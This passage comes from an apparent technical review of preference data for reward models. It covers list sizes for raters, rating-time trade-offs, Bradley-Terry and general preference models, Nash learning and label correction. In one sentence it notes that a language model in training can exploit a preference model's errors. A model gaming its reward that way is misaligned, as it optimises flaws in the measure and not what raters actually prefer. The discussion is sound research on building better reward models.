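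Comparing outputs only within prompts also leaves the scores for different prompts without a common scale. If no rater ever compares an answer about wool with an answer about ibuprofen, a reward model could add 10 points to every wool answer and fit the data equally well. This doesn't change which wool answer scores higher, but it causes trouble if the developer uses one cutoff for all prompts, for example to discard every answer that scores below zero. Zhu and colleagues note that their results also hold when the outputs in a list answer different prompts. However, raters may not be able to compare such outputs reliably, since it isn't clear what it means for a good stain-removal tip to be better than a good medical answer.

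Overlapping lists can connect a large set of outputs for the same prompt without anyone ranking them all. For example, a developer with 20 outputs can give each rater four at random to rank. Two outputs that never share a list can still be compared through outputs that appeared with both. Hajek and colleagues prove that this random assignment is close to the best possible if the combined length of the lists grows slightly faster than the number of outputs in the set. If the lists split into two groups with no output in common, no method can put both groups on one scale.

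More outputs per prompt may also help in testing reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that accuracy on test sets with more responses per prompt better predicted how a language model would perform after training against the reward model. The study tested evaluation in a synthetic setting, so it doesn't show that longer lists are better for training.

### What a score does with cycles and missing preferences

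If no set of scores fits people's preferences, a reward model can't represent them, however much data it is trained on. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training then converges to the closest win rates that scores can produce, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores predict the following:

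| Preference | Raters | Scores, pairs equally common | Scores, A–C pair ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 60% | 47% |
| B over C | 90% | 60% | 47% |
| C over A | 60% | 30% | 56% |

When the pairs are equally common, the reward model ranks the outputs A, B, C. It reverses the preference for C over A and reduces two very strong preferences to weak ones. If the dataset contains ten times as many comparisons of A with C, the order becomes C, B, A, although the raters' preferences are the same. When preferences do fit a set of scores, the mix of pairs affects how quickly the model learns but not what it eventually learns.

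In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the average error in predicted win rates after 131,072 comparisons was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences fitted a set of scores and 6.6 points when they didn't. More data would not eliminate all of the error in the second case.

Missing preferences don't produce this kind of visible error. If raters decline to compare a consoling poem with a blunt one, and the developer drops those abstentions, the difference between the reward model's scores for the two poems may depend on how raters compared each with a third. The resulting preference looks as definite as one that raters stated directly.

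### General preference models and Nash learning

A general preference model takes a prompt and two outputs and returns the probability that people prefer the first to the second, rather than scoring each output separately. It can therefore predict 90%, 90% and 60% in the example above. But it must return a probability for every pair, so it has no special way to represent incomparability.

With no score to maximize, the developer needs another goal for the language model. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, treats training as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the one whose answer the preference model favors wins. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can improve its chances of winning by changing how it answers. In the example, the equilibrium is to write A 44% of the time, B 11% and C 44%. No answer beats this mixture more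 than half the time, whereas always writing A would lose to C 60% of the time.

This avoids a predictable loss, but it doesn't identify the best answer, and users who ask the same question may get different answers. In a variant called Stackelberg learning, one language model answers first and the other receives that answer before it responds.

General preference models also need more data. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, released in October 2026, illustrate this with K outputs and n judgments of every pair. They assume that the preferences really do come from scores, with A beating B at a rate of ½ plus the difference between the two scores. A general estimate uses only the n judgments of a pair to predict its win rate. A score-based estimate also uses each output's comparisons with all the others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest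 errors are at most

$$\text{general: } \sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad\qquad \text{scores: } \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}$$

The general bound is larger by a factor that grows roughly as √K. With nine outputs, 100 judgments per pair and δ at 5%, the general bound is 19 percentage points and the other is 11. The general method would need about three times as many judgments to reach 11.

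A larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error, and Formenti and colleagues call the argument heuristic. But in their example, the general estimate also has a larger standard error. For K closely matched outputs, it is √(K/2) times as large, or 2.1 times with nine outputs.

The example favors scores because it assumes that they are correct. If the true win rate of a pair differs from the closest score-based prediction by c percentage points, the score-based estimate keeps that error however many judgments the developer collects. With nine outputs and n judgments per pair, the general estimate becomes more accurate when c exceeds about 44/√n. That threshold is 4.4 points with 100 judgments per pair, but 44 points with one, as in most preference datasets. Even a unanimous preference is only 50 points from an even split.

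In practice, general preference models are neural networks that generalize across prompts and pairs, so they need less data than this calculation suggests. They can still be wrong in more ways, and a language model in training can exploit their errors. Whether they justify the extra annotations depends on how strong and regular the cycles in raters' preferences are.

Developers needn't spread those annotations evenly. Formenti and colleagues trained five general preference models on separate parts of an AI-labeled dataset, then tested the models' average prediction on new pairs. It matched the AI system's label 92.0% of the time on the tenth of pairs where the models agreed most closely, and 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most. A developer could send the pairs with the most disagreement to human raters, though the researchers haven't yet tested whether retraining on such pairs makes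 a preference model harder to exploit.

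## Choosing how many outputs to show a rater

In recent projects, developers mostly show raters a small number of outputs at once, and few explain why they chose that number.

### List sizes in 2025 and 2026

Most public datasets from these two years show raters two outputs at a time. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair of chatbot responses. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images as well as text, also used pairs and let raters call the two responses equivalent. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes, each between two AI-generated images. Raters can often also report how strongly they prefer one output, on scales that Lambert describes as having five or eight points.

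Projects with longer lists often ask for less than a full ranking. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed people four chatbot responses and asked only for the favorite. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describes four as the most that projects usually show. Raters for *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, saw five responses, rated each for relevance and fluency, and then picked the best. The stated aim was to keep ratings consistent and limit mental effort.

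Some tests of image generators use full rankings. People ranked three images at a time for *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) and four for *DyCoRM* (2026). In ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), raters rank several responses that an existing reward model has already put in a suggested order. This saves effort, but a tired rater can accept the suggestion without checking it, and the new reward model then learns the old one's mistakes. InstructGPT's rankings of up to nine texts look unusually long by comparison.

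Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for such design choices. Ranking five responses is faster than judging all ten pairs separately, which is the usual argument for longer lists and the one given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). But few developers would pay for all ten pairs, and they would more likely spend the time on pairs from new prompts. Whole rankings, like pairwise comparisons, reveal only the differences between scores, so training on them does not teach a reward model an absolute scale, contrary to what the guide says.

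Asking raters for a favorite also produces less information than the number of pairs suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 four-way choices from Community Alignment into 9,432 pairs. If the four responses are equally good, each choice gives as much information as 1.5 independent comparisons, so the whole set gives as much as about 4,700.

A longer list helps little if its outputs are all alike. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 language models and used an AI judge to classify the values they reflected. On average, only 15% of these sets included a response that reflected traditional values, although a substantial share of the 15,000 people they surveyed leaned toward those values. If the samples are independent, sets of nine would include such a response at most 31% of the time. Asking for four responses "that represent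 diverse values" raised the share from 15% to 60%.

### What an hour of rating buys

The following example uses invented times. Suppose a rater needs 30 seconds to read a prompt, 60 seconds to read each output, and 10 seconds to compare two outputs she has already read. Sorting 2, 4 or 9 outputs by binary insertion takes at most 1, 5 or 21 comparisons. A list of four therefore takes 30 + 4 × 60 + 5 × 10 = 320 seconds. In an hour, she can complete:

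| Outputs per list (K) | Seconds per list | Prompts per hour | Pairs per hour | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 11.3 | 67.5 | 43 |
| 9 | 780 | 4.6 | 166 | 57 |

The last column uses the values given earlier for rankings of equally good outputs. An hour spent ranking lists of nine yields 7.4 times as many pairwise comparisons as an hour spent on pairs, but only 2.5 times as much information. The rater reads about the same number of outputs in each case (45, 45 and 42), so the gain comes almost entirely from using each output in more comparisons.

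The best list size depends on how the rater spends her time. If the prompt is a rental contract that takes ten minutes to read, lists of nine are worth 6.7 times as much per hour as pairs, because she reads the contract once for nine answers instead of once for two. If she has to reread an answer whenever she compares it, so that each comparison takes 60 seconds instead of 10, lists of four and lists of nine are both worth about 24 comparisons an hour, even if she makes no extra mistakes on the longer list.

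### What happens if longer lists cause more errors

Suppose two answers are equally likely to be the better one, and the rater picks the wrong one with probability e. Her judgment then carries this many bits of information:

$$I(e) = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Each comparison gives 0.19 bits of information at an error rate of 25% and 0.07 bits at 35%. If the answers are independent, the higher error rate removes about two-thirds of the information in each comparison.

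If raters get 25% of pairs wrong in lists of four and 35% wrong in lists of nine, an hour of short lists yields 12.7 bits from 67.5 pairs, and an hour of long lists yields 11 bits from 166 pairs. Even this comparison favors the long lists, because it treats every pair in a ranking as independent. By the last column of the table, an hour of nine-output lists falls from 57 comparisons to the equivalent of 20, less than an hour of simple pairs provides at the 25% error rate.

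Counting pairs also overstates how much the error rate can rise before longer lists lose their advantage. By that count, lists of nine are better than lists of four until their error rate reaches 34%. Allowing for the overlap between pairs lowers that threshold to 28%.

A pair count also doesn't measure how well a reward model will handle new prompts. In the earlier example about brevity, with a variation between prompts of 0.25, an hour of rating gives squared errors (multiplied by 100) of 5.6 with pairs, 4.5 with lists of four and 7.2 with lists of nine. Lists of four give the smallest error even though the calculation assumes that raters are equally careful at every length.

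These calculations cover only random errors, but longer lists may also change what raters pay attention to. A developer can find out only by testing raters on the actual task.

### A pilot that compares list sizes

A pilot could work as follows:

1. Generate nine outputs for each prompt from the same model, with the same settings. Draw the shorter lists from these at random, so that they aren't easier or harder on average.
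2. Assign raters at random to lists of two, four or nine, and shuffle the order of the outputs.
3. Give each group the same total rating time, such as 100 hours, and let the number of lists vary. At the speeds in the example, the groups would cover 2,250, 1,125 and 462 prompts.
4. Let raters mark ties and, with a separate button, decline to compare.
5. A few days later, show each rater some of the pairs from her lists on separate screens, and ask about each pair twice.
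6. Train a reward model on each group's data, starting from the same language model.
7. Compare the reward models on pairs from new prompts, using judgments from people who weren't in any of the groups.

Giving each group the same amount of time matters because the developer pays for raters' time. If every group instead ranked the same number of lists, the group with nine outputs per list would probably produce the best reward model simply because it did more work.

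Raters may also need a way to say that none of the outputs is good enough, because a forced ranking always puts one first. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, two people marked which of four replies were acceptable and could mark none. Both rejected all four replies in 20 of 400 situations, and at least one of them did so in 46.

The method described earlier uses the repeated pairs to show whether rankings contain more errors than separate choices do. It won't reveal every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Asking some raters to explain their choices can expose such misunderstandings.

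The test pairs should be judged by the people whose judgments the developer wants to predict. Coyne distinguishes raters who apply the developer's own standards, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have a say because they represent the public. In the first case, the developer's staff can judge the test pairs. In the third case, the developer needs a representative sample, and disagreement among its members isn't a sign of poor work.

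Even a perfect reward model won't match every rater's choice in a test set. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time. If they were equally error-prone on every pair, each choice matched their usual preference 80% of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual preference would score 80%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore tests models only on pairs where raters called one output "much better". This makes the test more reliable, but it would hide any advantage that one list size has on close pairs.

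The test also has to be large. Suppose two reward models score 70% and 72%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of the test pairs. A developer would need about 2,900 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them at 160 seconds each would take 130 hours, more than any one group spent producing its training data.

Random differences between training runs can also hide small effects. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models 30 times per method and still couldn't distinguish a gain of 0.6 points from chance. A developer should therefore train several models on each group's data.

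The results could favor either choice:

| Measurement | Favors a shorter list | Favors a longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy after equal rating time | Falls or stays level as lists grow | Rises as lists grow |
| Errors in rankings compared with separate choices | Increase with list size | Stay about the same |
| Reading time per output | Drops sharply in long lists | Stays about the same |
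| Ties and abstentions on comparable pairs | Become more common | Stay about the same |
| Type of answer that wins | Changes, for example toward heavier formatting | Is the same at every list size |

The first measurement should usually decide how many outputs to show, and the others help explain its result. If errors increase but the longer lists still produce a more accurate reward model, the extra comparisons are worth the noise. The last row is an exception because a change in the kind of output that wins suggests that raters are using different criteria. A small gain in average accuracy may not make up for a reward model that overvalues formatting.

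If the reward models are equally accurate, the shorter list is the safer choice because it covers more prompts. The test consists of pairs, however, which gives the group that rated pairs a slight advantage. As a check, the developer can have each reward model pick the best of nine new outputs and ask people to compare the picks. The developer should repeat the pilot if outputs become much longer, since the result depends on how quickly people can read them.

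### Overlapping lists

A developer who wants to compare many outputs doesn't have to show them all to one person. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 15 responses to each question and split them among many raters, who scored single responses from 1 to 5 or compared two at a time.

Short rankings can also cover a large set if they overlap. Thirteen outputs form 78 pairs, and 13 lists of four can include every pair exactly once, with each output appearing in four lists. At the speeds in the example, ranking all 13 lists takes 69 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for one person to rank all 13 outputs together.

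A faster design uses four lists of four outputs. One output, A, appears in every list, and the other 12 are divided among them. This takes 21 minutes and gives as much information as 15 independent comparisons, while the single long ranking gives as much as 20. Four people can share the work, and none has to keep 13 answers in mind. However, outputs in different lists can be compared only through A. If B and E are in different lists, the estimated difference between them combines the errors of two estimates, B against A and A against E, so its variance is about twice as large as for two outputs in the same list. Misreading A would also affect every comparison between lists. Using several shared outputs reduces this risk.

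### Best-worst choice and partial rankings

A developer can also reduce the work by asking for only the best and worst outputs. With four outputs, this settles five of the six pairs but saves very little time, because finding the best and worst takes at most four comparisons and a full ranking takes at most five. With nine outputs, it takes at most 12 comparisons instead of 21. In the example, this shortens the task by 12%, from 780 seconds to 690, but the developer doesn't learn the rater's preference in 21 of the 36 pairs.

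Best-worst choice saves little time because the rater spends most of her time reading, and she has to read every output either way. A better reason to use it is that she may have no real preference among the middle outputs, in which case the comparisons it leaves out would have been mostly noise.

Ranking only the top few outputs involves the same trade-off, and the reward model also learns little about bad outputs. *IndoPref*'s format avoids the second problem because raters score all five responses before choosing a favorite. A developer can use the favorite as a strict preference and treat small differences between the other scores with caution.

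### Sorting by pairs

Software can also show one pair at a time and use earlier answers to choose the next pair. In *TIT-Score* (2025), 15 people compared images from 13 models in pairs, with ties allowed, and the researchers settled a result for every pair before ranking the images. If all 15 people judged all 78 pairs, that makes 1,170 judgments per prompt. Binary insertion, which uses earlier answers to choose pairs, would need at most 37 pairs, or 555 judgments, but it can't reveal a cycle in the majority's preferences.

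In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) combine a sorting algorithm with a rule for when to stop collecting votes. The algorithm chooses two language models to compare, and people vote on the models' answers to a series of prompts. Each model has a running total that starts at 1. In one possible setting, a vote for a model multiplies its total by 1.5 and the other model's by 0.5. Voting stops when either total reaches 20, which keeps the chance of choosing the worse model at or below 5%.

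This method uses fewer votes on easy comparisons than on hard ones. It needs roughly 23 votes if people prefer one model 75% of the time, but about 150 if they prefer it 60% of the time, even with multipliers suited to that rate (1.2 and 0.8).

The method also saves votes by using a language model to predict which prompts will produce a clear preference. It uses those prompts more often and adjusts the totals to compensate. In tests on synthetic and real data, it produced accurate rankings with about 7–22% of the full evaluation budget.

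But the method ranks models by their average performance over many prompts, rather than ranking individual outputs. Raters can compare two models on hundreds of prompts, but each rater can give only one fresh vote on a pair of answers to one prompt, so 23 votes on that pair would require 23 people. Reward models usually learn more from one vote on each of 23 prompts than from 23 votes on one pair.

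### Choosing the most informative lists

Active selection aims to choose the lists that will teach the reward model the most. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, describe each output by a vector of features, x, and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them. If π(S) is the share of tasks that use list S, their method chooses these shares to maximize

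$$\log\det\Big(\sum_S \pi(S) \sum_{j<k \in S} (x_j - x_k)(x_j - x_k)^\top\Big)$$

The determinant is large when the lists contain outputs that differ on every feature that affects the score. Suppose the features are accuracy and clarity, each 0 or 1. If raters compare only answers that differ only in accuracy, the determinant is 0 because the data contain no information about clarity. If half the comparisons differ only in accuracy and half only in clarity, it is 0.25. If half compare an answer that is both accurate and clear with one that is neither, and half compare an accurate but unclear answer with a clear but inaccurate one, it is 1.

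The last kind of comparison is informative in theory because it shows how raters weigh accuracy against clarity. But people also find it the hardest and are most likely to have no preference. The method doesn't allow for this because it assumes that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model.

Finding the best lists takes a lot of computation, since 100 outputs can form about 17 trillion lists of ten. Thekumparampil and colleagues therefore examine a random sample of lists at each step and give more weight to the best one in the sample. They tested the method on three collections of questions, two with 100 possible answers per question and one with seven. The method produced better rankings than choosing lists at random, and the results improved with longer lists.

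This doesn't show that people should rank longer lists, because the feedback came either from a simulation or from existing rankings that the researchers treated as free of error. They also used the same number of lists for each list size, so the longer lists included more outputs in total. The researchers say people can't give good feedback on a large number of choices, so their method splits a large set into short lists.

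### Research reports and agent transcripts

The case for short lists is stronger when each output takes many minutes to read. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preferences on AI-written research reports for more than 5,000 questions. At least three experts, each with a master's degree or higher, judged each pair of reports and had to choose one. The guidelines suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair, which adds up to at least 2,500 hours. At that pace, a list of nine reports would take 45 minutes or more just to read.

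The researchers first removed reports with obvious errors and kept the two best for each question, because easy comparisons add little to a reward model's training. This used the experts' time well but made ties more likely, and the experts could not report ties.

A transcript of an AI agent's work, with every command it ran and every file it changed, can take as long to read as a report. Suppose each transcript takes ten minutes, and the other times are as in the earlier example. A list of nine takes 94 minutes, and by the end the rater has to remember a transcript she read more than an hour ago. If she spends two minutes looking back at the transcripts for each comparison, an hour of lists of four is worth 70% more than an hour of pairs, but moving from four to nine adds only 23%. An increase in errors from 25% to just over 27% would cancel that 23% gain.

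Dividing the judgment into steps can make long outputs easier to compare. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first scored each search answer on its own for factual support, safety and format, then compared the answers side by side. With agent transcripts, a rater could note whether each agent completed the task and whether it did anything harmful, then use those notes to compare the transcripts two at a time. An AI-written summary would save more reading, but it might omit the action that should have decided the comparison.

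### Response time and agreement between raters

Developers would learn more from each pair if they knew how strong the preference was. People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, so developers might be able to estimate that strength from response time, without asking raters for more. But response time also depends on how fast the rater is and how long the answers are.

*ResponseRank*, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by the same rater. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster choices. In simulations where faster choices did signal stronger preferences, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61–83% of the data.

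Response time was a poor measure of preference strength with real people. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgments per pair. They suggest that the times were uninformative because raters also had to explain their choices and answer further questions. Measuring strength by how many of the four raters agreed raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Using the strength that raters reported raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been due to chance.

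This is a reason to consider spending money on more raters per pair before adding more outputs per list. Response time would be even harder to use with rankings, because one time for a list of nine outputs doesn't show which comparisons were quick. Response time is more useful for spotting careless work. Lv and colleagues, for example, flagged pairs of reports that an expert judged in under three minutes. In a pilot, a sharp fall in time per output would be a similar warning.

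### Correcting inconsistent pairs

Developers can also check the labels they already have. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a set of 40 million pairs from public sources. People first verified a small set of pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the verified pairs that it predicted wrongly or with low confidence, and searched the unverified data for similar pairs. They retrieved up to eight for each wrong prediction, and fewer when the prediction was correct and had high confidence. AI judges relabeled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified examples as a guide, and the researchers repeated the process.

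For the rest of the data, the researchers kept pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model and sent the others to AI judges. They also trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a further filter. This left 26 million pairs.

Checking the data mattered more than adding to it. In an earlier version of the dataset, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs produced no improvement over the initial model. Liu and colleagues also compared three ways for people to check labels:

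| What the human checkers had | Gain in average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and detailed instructions | 3.2 points |

The same people worked on three similar subsets of the data, which had differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking. The first gain could therefore be noise, but the last is too large to be. All the tasks involved pairs, so the experiment doesn't compare list sizes, but it suggests that a rater with ten spare minutes may help a reward model more by checking facts in two answers than by skimming seven others.

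The method treats disagreement as a mistake to correct, which is reasonable when one answer contains a false claim. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels must have been wrong. But a pair that raters find incomparable has no correct label to restore, and the reward model will misclassify a real cycle as an error. To preserve such cases, a developer should ask several people about the disputed pairs, allowing ties and abstentions, before relabeling them.
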